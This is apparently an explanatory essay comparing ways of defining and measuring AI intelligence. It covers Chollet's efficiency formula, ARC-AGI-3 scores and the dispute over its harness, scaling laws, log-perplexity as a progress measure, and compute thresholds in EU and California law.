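Chollet calculates the last three from the lengths of computer programs. If the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, and the learner starts with 200 of those bits, the learner's priors for that task are 0.2. Priors can't exceed 1, because a learner can't start with more than the whole solution. The full version also gives more weight to tasks we value more, and averages over the different sets of examples that could teach each task. Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, it is precisely defined but can't be computed in general.

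Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to start from a chosen range of tasks, whereas Legg and Hutter try to cover every possible environment. He also thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when looking for the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which lets a person learn to climb, swim and play basketball, but not survive on Venus.

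Chollet's formula doesn't include training compute. Under his definition, the fact that a model took 10²⁷ FLOP to train is not by itself a reason to think it unintelligent. It would also have to have needed a lot of data or built-in knowledge. Heavy compute often goes along with these, but not always. The BabyLM winner, for example, used a lot of compute on a small amount of text.

### Three learners

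In this invented example, three learners study the same task. To keep it simple, I count experience in examples instead of bits, set generalisation difficulty to 1, and assume each learner started with knowledge worth ten examples.

| Learner | Accuracy | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 90% | 10 | 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.045 |
| Elm | 90% | 10,000 | 0.9 ÷ 10,010 = 0.00009 |
| Fir | 99% | 10,000 | 0.99 ÷ 10,010 = 0.0001 |

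Dogwood and Elm are equally capable, but Dogwood's score is 500 times as high as Elm's. Fir makes a tenth as many mistakes as either of them, yet Dogwood's score is about 450 times as high as Fir's. A hospital choosing a system to read scans would want Fir, unless it had only ten scans of a new disease to train it on, in which case it would want Dogwood.

The ranking also depends on what the learners knew at the start. If Dogwood began with knowledge worth 9,990 examples and Elm began with none, both would score 0.9 ÷ 10,000. Chollet includes priors in the formula because otherwise a developer could make a program look like an efficient learner by giving it most of the answer beforehand.

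### Achievement, expertise and childhood

Psychologists draw a similar distinction between what people have learned and how able they are, and in 2024 Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed applying it to machines. They define achievement as what someone has learned through instruction, such as school French, and expertise as a very high level of skill in one area after long practice. They define intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve novel goals. Someone who has practised the exact questions on an IQ test will get a high score, but the score no longer measures intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had so far shown artificial achievement and expertise more than artificial intelligence.

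Their definition requires novelty, but it doesn't account for how much training a system needed. A system that trained on the whole mathematical literature and then settled an open question could therefore count as intelligent, depending on how new the goal has to be. A particular theorem may be new, but the models have practised proving theorems more than any person has.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how children learn so much from so little. In a 2014 experiment by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues, preschool children and university students saw a machine that lit up when someone put certain blocks on it. In one version, only a combination of blocks worked. The children were better than the students at discovering this, because the students tended to assume that a single block would be enough.

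Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies, more like a library than a child, because they pass on what people have already found out, while children find things out by trying them. In 2023, she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models whether they would use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler has the most in common with a compass, but you can trace round the bottom of a teapot. The children usually chose the teapot, and did so more often than the models of the time.

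Young children pose a problem for both views. A four-year-old can do far less than a student, so on the capability view the child is much less intelligent. The child might be more intelligent on the efficiency view, at least at learning how unfamiliar machines work. IQ scores avoid this problem by adjusting for age, but a language model has no obvious age group.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Chollet built the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test learning from a handful of examples. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The best models now get 98.5% on the first and almost 96% on the second, according to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

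The foundation suspects that the models had a lot of practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle given to Google's Gemini 3 as a grid of numbers. The prompt didn't say which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the right ones, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta. That suggests the training data contained many ARC puzzles. A company could also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, which would be what Chollet described as buying skill.

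ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols such as key icons, and rely on basic ideas that almost everyone has, such as the idea that objects persist and can bump into each other. Later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private and made them unlike the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help little.

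The score depends on how many actions a player takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. An AI system's score for the level is the baseline divided by the system's own number of actions, squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count for nothing.

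Squaring makes low scores look even lower. A system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, with four times as many actions as people, would score about 0.4%. The best models scored close to that at launch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2%.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. This does not imply that a typical person finishes every game. Still, many games were finished by six or more people, and the median successful attempt took about eight minutes.

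### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores stayed below 1% into May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. They then rose very quickly, though the rate depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The alternative is a provider adapter, which also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

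| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores from October and November come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, an article on results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model's 62.7% score cost about $26,000 and its 99.9% score about $19,000. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

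The gap between the harnesses led to an argument in July. OpenAI had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on simple-looking games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI blamed the official harness. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that using one standard setup, without companies' own settings, makes the comparison between models fair.

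Both sides have a point, but OpenAI's matters more for a comparison with people. No one would test a person's ability to learn a game by wiping most of their memory after each move. And unlike a harness full of human advice about the games, a provider adapter contains no strategy for any game, so the model can learn the rules only by working them out for itself. The foundation tested one such harness, built by researchers at Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the score on another stayed at 0%.

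In April the foundation said that beating the test would mean matching human action efficiency on unfamiliar private games. With the adapter, the best models have now done this on the 55 private games used to test them. For anyone who defines intelligence as learning efficiently and trusts this test, that is strong evidence that current AI is intelligent. Sceptics who want to resist that conclusion can now use some of the objections below, as well as people who defend the capability view.

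### Fast learners that achieve little

If intelligence is efficiency, a system that quickly learns a few easy things can outrank one that slowly learns almost everything. Suppose one learner masters one task out of ten after 10 examples and can't learn the others at all. A second masters all ten, but needs 1,000 examples for each. If the tasks are equally difficult, mastery counts as full skill and neither learner has priors, the score for a mastered task is one divided by the number of examples needed. The first learner scores 1/10 on one task and zero on nine, for an average of 0.01. The second scores 1/1,000 on every task, for an average of 0.001, so the first counts as ten times as intelligent even though it can't learn nine of the ten tasks.

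A defender of Chollet's formula can reply that the list of tasks is too short. If there were 1,000 tasks and the first learner could still master only one, its average would fall to 0.0001, below the second learner's. A longer list avoids the most absurd rankings, but the order now depends on how many tasks the list includes, and the two learners would tie at exactly 100.

There are real systems a little like the first learner. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles. As the title says, it got 44%. Case and Danger went further in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and used no neural network. Their program solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle, or about 3,800 correct solutions for a dollar. Both are impressive pieces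 of engineering, and the first shows that a network can learn a surprising amount from very little data. But neither system can hold a conversation, and few people would call either one more intelligent than GPT-6 Astra. (The second also relies on pattern-matchers that its makers wrote by hand, which Chollet's formula would count as priors.)

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, one speaker doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is one way of being intelligent. The example of the two learners supports this view. Measuring efficiency adds something that a list of skills leaves out, but it is a poor replacement for the list.

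### Which learner are we measuring?

A language model can learn after training too. Its parameters don't change during a conversation, but it computes each new token from the whole conversation so far, so it can use a rule it read or worked out earlier.

A trained model can learn quickly from material it is given. In 2024 Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost nothing in Kalamang is available online. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

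ARC-AGI-3 also measures learning within a conversation. The foundation noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. This learning depends heavily on memory, and keeping its earlier work helped the model more than thinking harder about each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, which preserved that work, the model scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning. With the standard harness and maximum reasoning, it scored 62.7%.

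Chollet's formula gives very different results depending on whether the learner is the training process or the finished model. The training process starts with almost no priors and takes in far more text than any person could read, so its efficiency is very low. For the finished model, the training data counts as priors rather than experience, and only to the extent that it contains part of the solution to the new task, which may be very little for a truly unfamiliar game. Since the value for priors can't exceed 1, the penalty is limited even for a model trained on everything ever written.

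It is fair to leave out the model's training because we also leave out what people learned before the test. The adults in the ARC-AGI-3 study had decades of experience, and many had presumably played video games, yet the foundation counted only the actions they took in the test. If we include the model's training, we should include their childhoods. A person would still have needed much less language than the model, but that is a difference in how the learners were produced, and the game compares the learners themselves.

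It makes sense to measure the training when asking whether today's methods are as good as a child's brain, and the finished model when asking whether it will cope with a new job. Anyone judging the finished model should also consider how little it retains from one task to the next. GPT-6 Astra keeps its notes during a game but starts the next one from scratch, whereas a person in the study played about nine games in a session and could have been getting better at the whole genre.

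### The training behind each action

Another weakness of counting actions is that a company can secretly prepare a model for the test. The foundation keeps its private games secret and refuses to put systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3 on the official leaderboard, but it can't inspect how a general-purpose model was trained. A developer could have made thousands of similar games and trained the model on them. The foundation itself says this can raise scores without making a model better at anything else.

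Scores may have jumped from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months because the models became much better at learning unfamiliar rules, or because their developers trained them extensively on similar games. Both probably happened to some degree. The private games were designed to share few mechanics with the public ones, which makes it less likely that training on similar games explains the whole jump, but a sufficiently varied set of practice games could still include many of the private games' mechanics.

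The test also counts only actions that affect the game, so a model could consider a thousand possible moves before making one and lose no points. The foundation says that counting actions penalises brute force. That holds for trying things at random in the game, but not for searching through possibilities in the model's own reasoning, which is closer to what Deep Blue did.

This would be a serious flaw in a test of total effort, but it is less serious in a test of learning from experience. A player can't learn an unknown rule by thinking alone and has to act, for example by pressing a key to find out what it does.

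### Which resource should count?

A learner can be efficient with examples, actions, time, computation, energy or money, and the ranking of learners may depend on which of these is measured. ARC-AGI-3 combines several of them into a count of actions, which the foundation calls an "opinionated decision". GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on nearly every level, but it was far more expensive. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, whereas the people in the study received between $13 and $21 per game, including a $5 bonus for each one they solved.

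*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) adds time to Chollet's measure, restating it as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. Chollet mentioned that computation, time, energy and risk could be included, but left them out of the main formula.

There is a better case for including experience in the meaning of "intelligence" than for including other resources, such as electricity, which are better treated separately as resources the system uses. Intelligence is most useful in unfamiliar situations, where we have little experience almost by definition, but we aren't necessarily short of electricity. We wouldn't call Legg and Hutter's clever rat smarter than a person for having a smaller brain, but we might well if it needed fewer lessons.

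### Reporting two numbers

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, proposes reporting capability and efficiency separately instead of combining them into one number. Capability, which he calls adaptive reach, is a system's average chance of achieving its goal across a chosen set of environments. Efficiency is how much useful information the system gains relative to the energy it uses while learning. Information is useful only if it helps the system predict or control something that matters to its goal.

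Djordjevic illustrates this with three tiny learners. Each sees two bits, one of which determines the right action and the other of which is irrelevant. The first learner stores only the relevant bit, the second stores both, and the third stores only the irrelevant one. He assigns each the least energy physically possible for the bits it must erase over eight rounds, then tests them in environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information.

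| Learner | Accuracy in training | Useful bits | Efficiency | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 100% | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Memorises everything | 100% | 1 | 0.0417 | 0.54 |
| Memorises noise | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two look identical in training, but the memoriser uses more energy and does much worse when the surroundings change. The two measures give the same order in this example, but Djordjevic keeps them separate because they can differ. A trained model that has stopped learning gains no new information, so its current efficiency is zero. Dividing one by the other would make it completely unintelligent, however many problems it could solve. Two separate numbers would show that it has high capability but isn't currently learning.

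The proposal still requires choosing a resource, since Djordjevic divides by energy where Chollet divides by priors and experience. It would also be very hard to measure how much useful information a large language model contains, and the energy figures in his example are theoretical minimums. But the basic idea doesn't depend on his units. For a language model, the efficiency column would need at least two entries, one for training and one for learning within a conversation. GPT-6 Astra would do far worse than a person on the first, measured in words, and slightly better than the median person on the second, measured in moves in a game.

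## Does more training compute mean more intelligence?

Chollet's formula and Djordjevic's two numbers both leave out training compute, which the compute view treats as the number that matters most. There is a lot of evidence that among models built in much the same way, the one with more training compute will be better. This isn't true of all possible systems, because a company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on random letters and get one that can't do anything useful.

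### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that log-perplexity falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows by more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law.

DeepMind's 2022 formula, which Patel used to test whether a bigger network could make up for less data, is also a scaling law. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so engineers with a fixed compute budget have to choose between a bigger network and more text. The table shows the best choice at three budgets, calculated with DeepMind's published constants. The last column leaves out the error that no amount of training would remove.

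| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Part that more training could remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 5 billion | 0.3 trillion | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 41 billion | 4 trillion | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.80 | 0.11 |

Training with a hundred times as much compute roughly halves a model's removable error. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula behind this estimate in 2024 and got different constants, but their curve is also smooth and shows diminishing returns.

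Whether this supports Altman's formula, in which each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, depends on how we convert error into intelligence, and the scaling law doesn't determine which conversion to use. The formula is right if each halving of the removable error counts as one step, but wrong if intelligence is the fall in log-perplexity, because the first hundredfold increase in the table lowers log-perplexity by 0.23 and the next lowers it by only 0.11.

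Developers value scaling laws because these laws let them forecast a large model's error before paying to train it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error, measured as log-perplexity, from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company trained GPT-4 and these models by the same method, which is an important condition for such forecasts.

### Barak's "local" unit

In 2023 the computer scientist Boaz Barak called FLOP the "local" unit of intelligence. He limited the claim to models that share one network design and one training method. This is the best version of the compute view, and scaling laws support it directly.

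The restriction rules out many comparisons people want to make. A brain and a language model have different architectures and learn in different ways, so we couldn't conclude that they were equally intelligent even if both had used 10²⁴ FLOP.

"One way of training" also has to be defined quite narrowly. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training each model took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad academic exam and Gopher scored 60%. The architectures were nearly the same, so most of the difference came from how the engineers divided the compute between model size and data.

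### Newer data, newer recipes

Training methods and training text both change every year. In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment that separated the effects of the two. They trained small models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each, combining model recipes and data sets from successive years. Newer data cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

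If the gains from the new recipe and the new data multiply, together they reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 44. Altman's formula would still give the same score to two models trained with equal compute, even if one used the old recipe and data and would need about 44 times as much compute to match the other.

Some of the gain from data may come from uncounted compute, since developers increasingly use existing models to filter or write training text. The experiment was also tiny, using 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-millionth of a current 10²⁶ FLOP training run. Some improvements only help in large networks, so the figures could be quite different at that scale.

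Full-size models provide evidence too. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Epoch AI had estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. A Claude model at the 10²⁶ limit would have used only five times as much compute. By DeepMind's formula, that increase removes about a fifth of the removable error, which is far too little to explain how much models have improved since GPT-4. Most of the improvement must have come from better data, better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

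Outsiders who overestimated the figure probably assumed that such capable models needed more compute. An estimate based on that assumption can't be evidence for the compute view, because it already depends on a link between compute and capability.

### Pachocki's proposal

If compute is an unreliable guide, we could measure how well a model predicts, which is what developers use compute to improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He thinks the many techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to compress a huge amount of text.

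Compressing text and predicting it are the same problem. If a program can predict what comes next, it can give likely continuations short codes and unlikely ones long codes, so the whole file gets shorter.

Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each position in a text, we look up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. We take the natural logarithm, drop the minus sign and average the results. If the model gave three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is their average, 0.77.

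Predicting text well can take ability. To assign a high probability to the right number after "17 × 24 =", a model has to have memorised the product or worked it out. A model can better predict the next line of a program if it can identify what the program is for.

OpenAI measured its base models, after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning, on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model at the end of the chart.

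The new mathematics begins at roughly that last value. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) infers from the chart's labels that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same pre-training.

If these are averages per token, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. This small difference compounds with each token, so over 1,000 tokens the newer model gives the actual code a probability about 10¹⁰⁰ times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

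Benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that log-perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also tracks progress better than compute does, because it reflects improvements in data and algorithms as well as increases in compute. However, OpenAI's chart plots log-perplexity against time, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from extra compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

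Pachocki wants companies to agree on safety limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. For that purpose, it matters how fast log-perplexity is falling.

### Did progress speed up sevenfold?

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. "Pretraining loss" is another name for a base model's log-perplexity. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the unnamed model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

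The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from about four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend.

Much of the acceleration may also have been OpenAI catching up. According to gw, it was widely known that the company had failed to scale up its pre-training for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. If so, the flat line before 2026 reflects one company's difficulties, and part of the steep rise afterward is a one-time catch-up. Gw thought METR should have included this explanation in its analysis.

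Anthropic's data fits that account fairly well. Its log-perplexity also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's progress hadn't stalled beforehand.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small.

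Mowshowitz also raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old system and 970 under the new one, and two models compress it equally well. The newer model's average error per token is then about 3% higher, because the same total error is divided among fewer tokens. On a value of 0.91 that is nearly 0.03, more than a year of progress at the old rate. If uncorrected, the change would hide some real progress in 2024 and make the later acceleration look bigger.

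### GPT-4o and o3

Even a perfect measurement of log-perplexity would not reflect some of the largest improvements of the past few years. Showing this requires a separate measure of capability. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines the results of many benchmarks on a single scale.

Different models have taken different tests, and some tests are harder than others, so averaging the scores wouldn't work. Epoch AI instead estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so that a model gets more credit for doing well on a hard test. Some exam boards use a similar method to make scores from different papers comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 150, but the units are arbitrary and, as with IQ scores, the ratio between the two means nothing.

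In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan set OpenAI's values beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index. Faisal reports the following figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their scores on Epoch AI's capability scale are 22 points apart, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical log-perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

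Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, and log-perplexity doesn't reflect this because OpenAI measures it on the base model. Log-perplexity is also an average over single tokens, while solving a hard problem takes thousands. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, the figure rises to 90%, even though its first attempt at each step is no better.

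Kaplan concludes that log-perplexity gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text well will be at least fairly capable, but further training may make it much more capable. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. He wants to track capability after all training is finished, and to test whether models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

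Mowshowitz had made a similar criticism a few days earlier, writing that the measure misses "at least half the picture". By OpenAI's figures, there was little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, yet anyone who used both would have noticed a large difference between them. Mowshowitz still considered log-perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and wanted every leading company to publish it.

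The compute view fits this example slightly better. Training compute includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, so if o3 started from much the same base model as GPT-4o, it had more training compute as well as more capability. But the view still doesn't predict how much more capable o3 should be, since a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add far more or far less capability than a FLOP of pre-training.

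#### Two accelerations that don't match

The trends over time also differ. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as earlier models. OpenAI's log-perplexity was barely falling at the time. In 2026 it began to fall quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching acceleration.

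Progress also sped up at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, argues that the 2024 acceleration on Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models began improving faster in a similar way in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

On 5 December, METR's researchers suggested an explanation for the mismatch. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress on either can raise benchmark scores, and the balance between them has changed over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits o3 well, since o3 improved on GPT-4o mainly by making good use of a long chain of reasoning.

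The apparent mismatch also depends on the scales. We don't know whether equal steps in log-perplexity or on the index are equal steps in intelligence, and a line that is straight on one scale can bend on another. We can be surer that GPT-4o and o3 are a counterexample, because that comparison depends only on which model ranks higher, not on the size of the gap.

The 2024 acceleration may also have been limited to certain capabilities. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

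### Is log-perplexity a resource or a capability?

Log-perplexity measures how well a trained model predicts text, which is a capability. People often discuss it alongside compute and data because all three are facts about training, but compute and data are what developers put in. Two base models that predict the same text equally well get the same log-perplexity, even if one took a hundred times as much compute to train.

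In *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, Liu (2024) uses log-perplexity to measure how long a model could survive a Turing test. If a model's log-perplexity is 0.1 above the lowest possible value, an ideal judge reading a person's writing would need about 46 tokens to become 100-to-1 confident that the model hadn't written it. If the gap were 0.01, the judge would need about 460.

Liu then used a scaling law to estimate that training a model to produce human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, models had solved famous open problems at a tiny fraction of that cost. The estimate was so far off partly because imitation is a much stricter test than doing the work. To fool an ideal judge over thousands of words, a model has to match people's habits of phrasing and punctuation and even their mistakes, none of which is necessary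 for a correct proof.

Next-token prediction is therefore a narrow capability. Scoring models on it can also rank them differently from counting their right answers. On a quiz, for example, one model might give every correct answer a probability of 40% and split the rest evenly between two wrong ones. Its first choice is always right, and its log-perplexity is 0.92. A second model might give the correct answer 95% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, where it gives 70% to a wrong answer. It gets only half the questions right, but its log-perplexity is 0.63, and a lower score is better.

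Pachocki could reply that predicting a large and varied body of text is a much broader test than a quiz, and that o3 only harnesses intelligence its base model already had. There is some evidence for the second point. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The models did better on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the base models solved more problems when each model had hundreds of attempts at every problem. Reinforcement learning had apparently made good solutions more likely without adding many new ones. But researchers at Nvidia then trained a small model with reinforcement learning for much longer, and it solved some problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it had.

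Reinforcement learning seems to increase intelligence even where it only makes existing solutions more likely. If a person could solve a problem once in 300 tries, and couldn't tell which try had worked, learning to solve it on the first try would make them more intelligent in the ordinary sense. Log-perplexity is best understood as a measure of a model's potential after one stage of training. It is useful, especially for forecasting, but it doesn't replace a test of the finished system.

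### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers can use training compute as a simple way to pick out the models that deserve closer attention. This doesn't require measuring intelligence, and a rough correlation between compute and capability can be enough. Compute is also convenient because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can designate models below the threshold as systemic risks or change the threshold itself. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ operations and counts later reinforcement learning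 towards the total.

According to Anthropic's disclosure, most of its 2026 models fall below California's compute threshold and so wouldn't count as frontier models under that definition, even though some of them advanced the frontier. If Anthropic has trained any model above the threshold, the law still applies to the company, but the duties specific to each frontier model wouldn't apply to the models below it. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be above the EU's threshold and below California's.

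In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed compute threshold is likely to fail. Developers can improve a model after training with techniques that barely affect the FLOP count, such as giving it tools or more time to reason. Small models also overtake bigger ones. In one of her examples, a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, training Falcon took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the smaller model took less than a fifth of that.

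A defender of thresholds can accept all of this and still want one as a first filter. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and regulators can use better tests on the models above it. A dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious problem, and it becomes more likely as training gets more efficient. If Patel and Han's combined gain of 44 times held for the largest models, a developer could match an older model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with 2.3 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds.

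Hooker suggested changing thresholds over time, for instance to cover the models that used the most compute each year, and combining compute with other signs of risk. A threshold based on the largest training runs would keep the number of regulated models manageable. But it would rise as companies built bigger data centres, although it would have to fall to keep covering models of the same capability.

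## How does the choice of definition change the answer to whether AI is smarter than people?

Changing the definition can change the answer from yes to no, even when the facts stay the same. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a hypothetical 40-year-old research mathematician who has settled a few questions that other specialists tried and failed to answer.

| Standard | GPT-6 Astra | The mathematician | Who is ahead |
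|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capability | An early version solved ten long-open problems | A few such results in a career | GPT-6 Astra |
| Breadth of capability | Knows almost every academic subject, but fails most freelance jobs | Expert in one subject, competent at most of daily life | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Sample efficiency in training | Probably more than 10 trillion tokens | About 470 million words | The mathematician |
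| Sample efficiency after training | Learns most new games in fewer moves than the median person | Probably near the median | GPT-6 Astra, narrowly |
| Computation used | About 10²⁷ FLOP | About 10²⁴ FLOP | GPT-6 Astra on the compute view, the mathematician if less is better |
| Cost per finished task | Under $2,000 per open problem, not counting failures | $2,000 pays for about a week | GPT-6 Astra on these problems |

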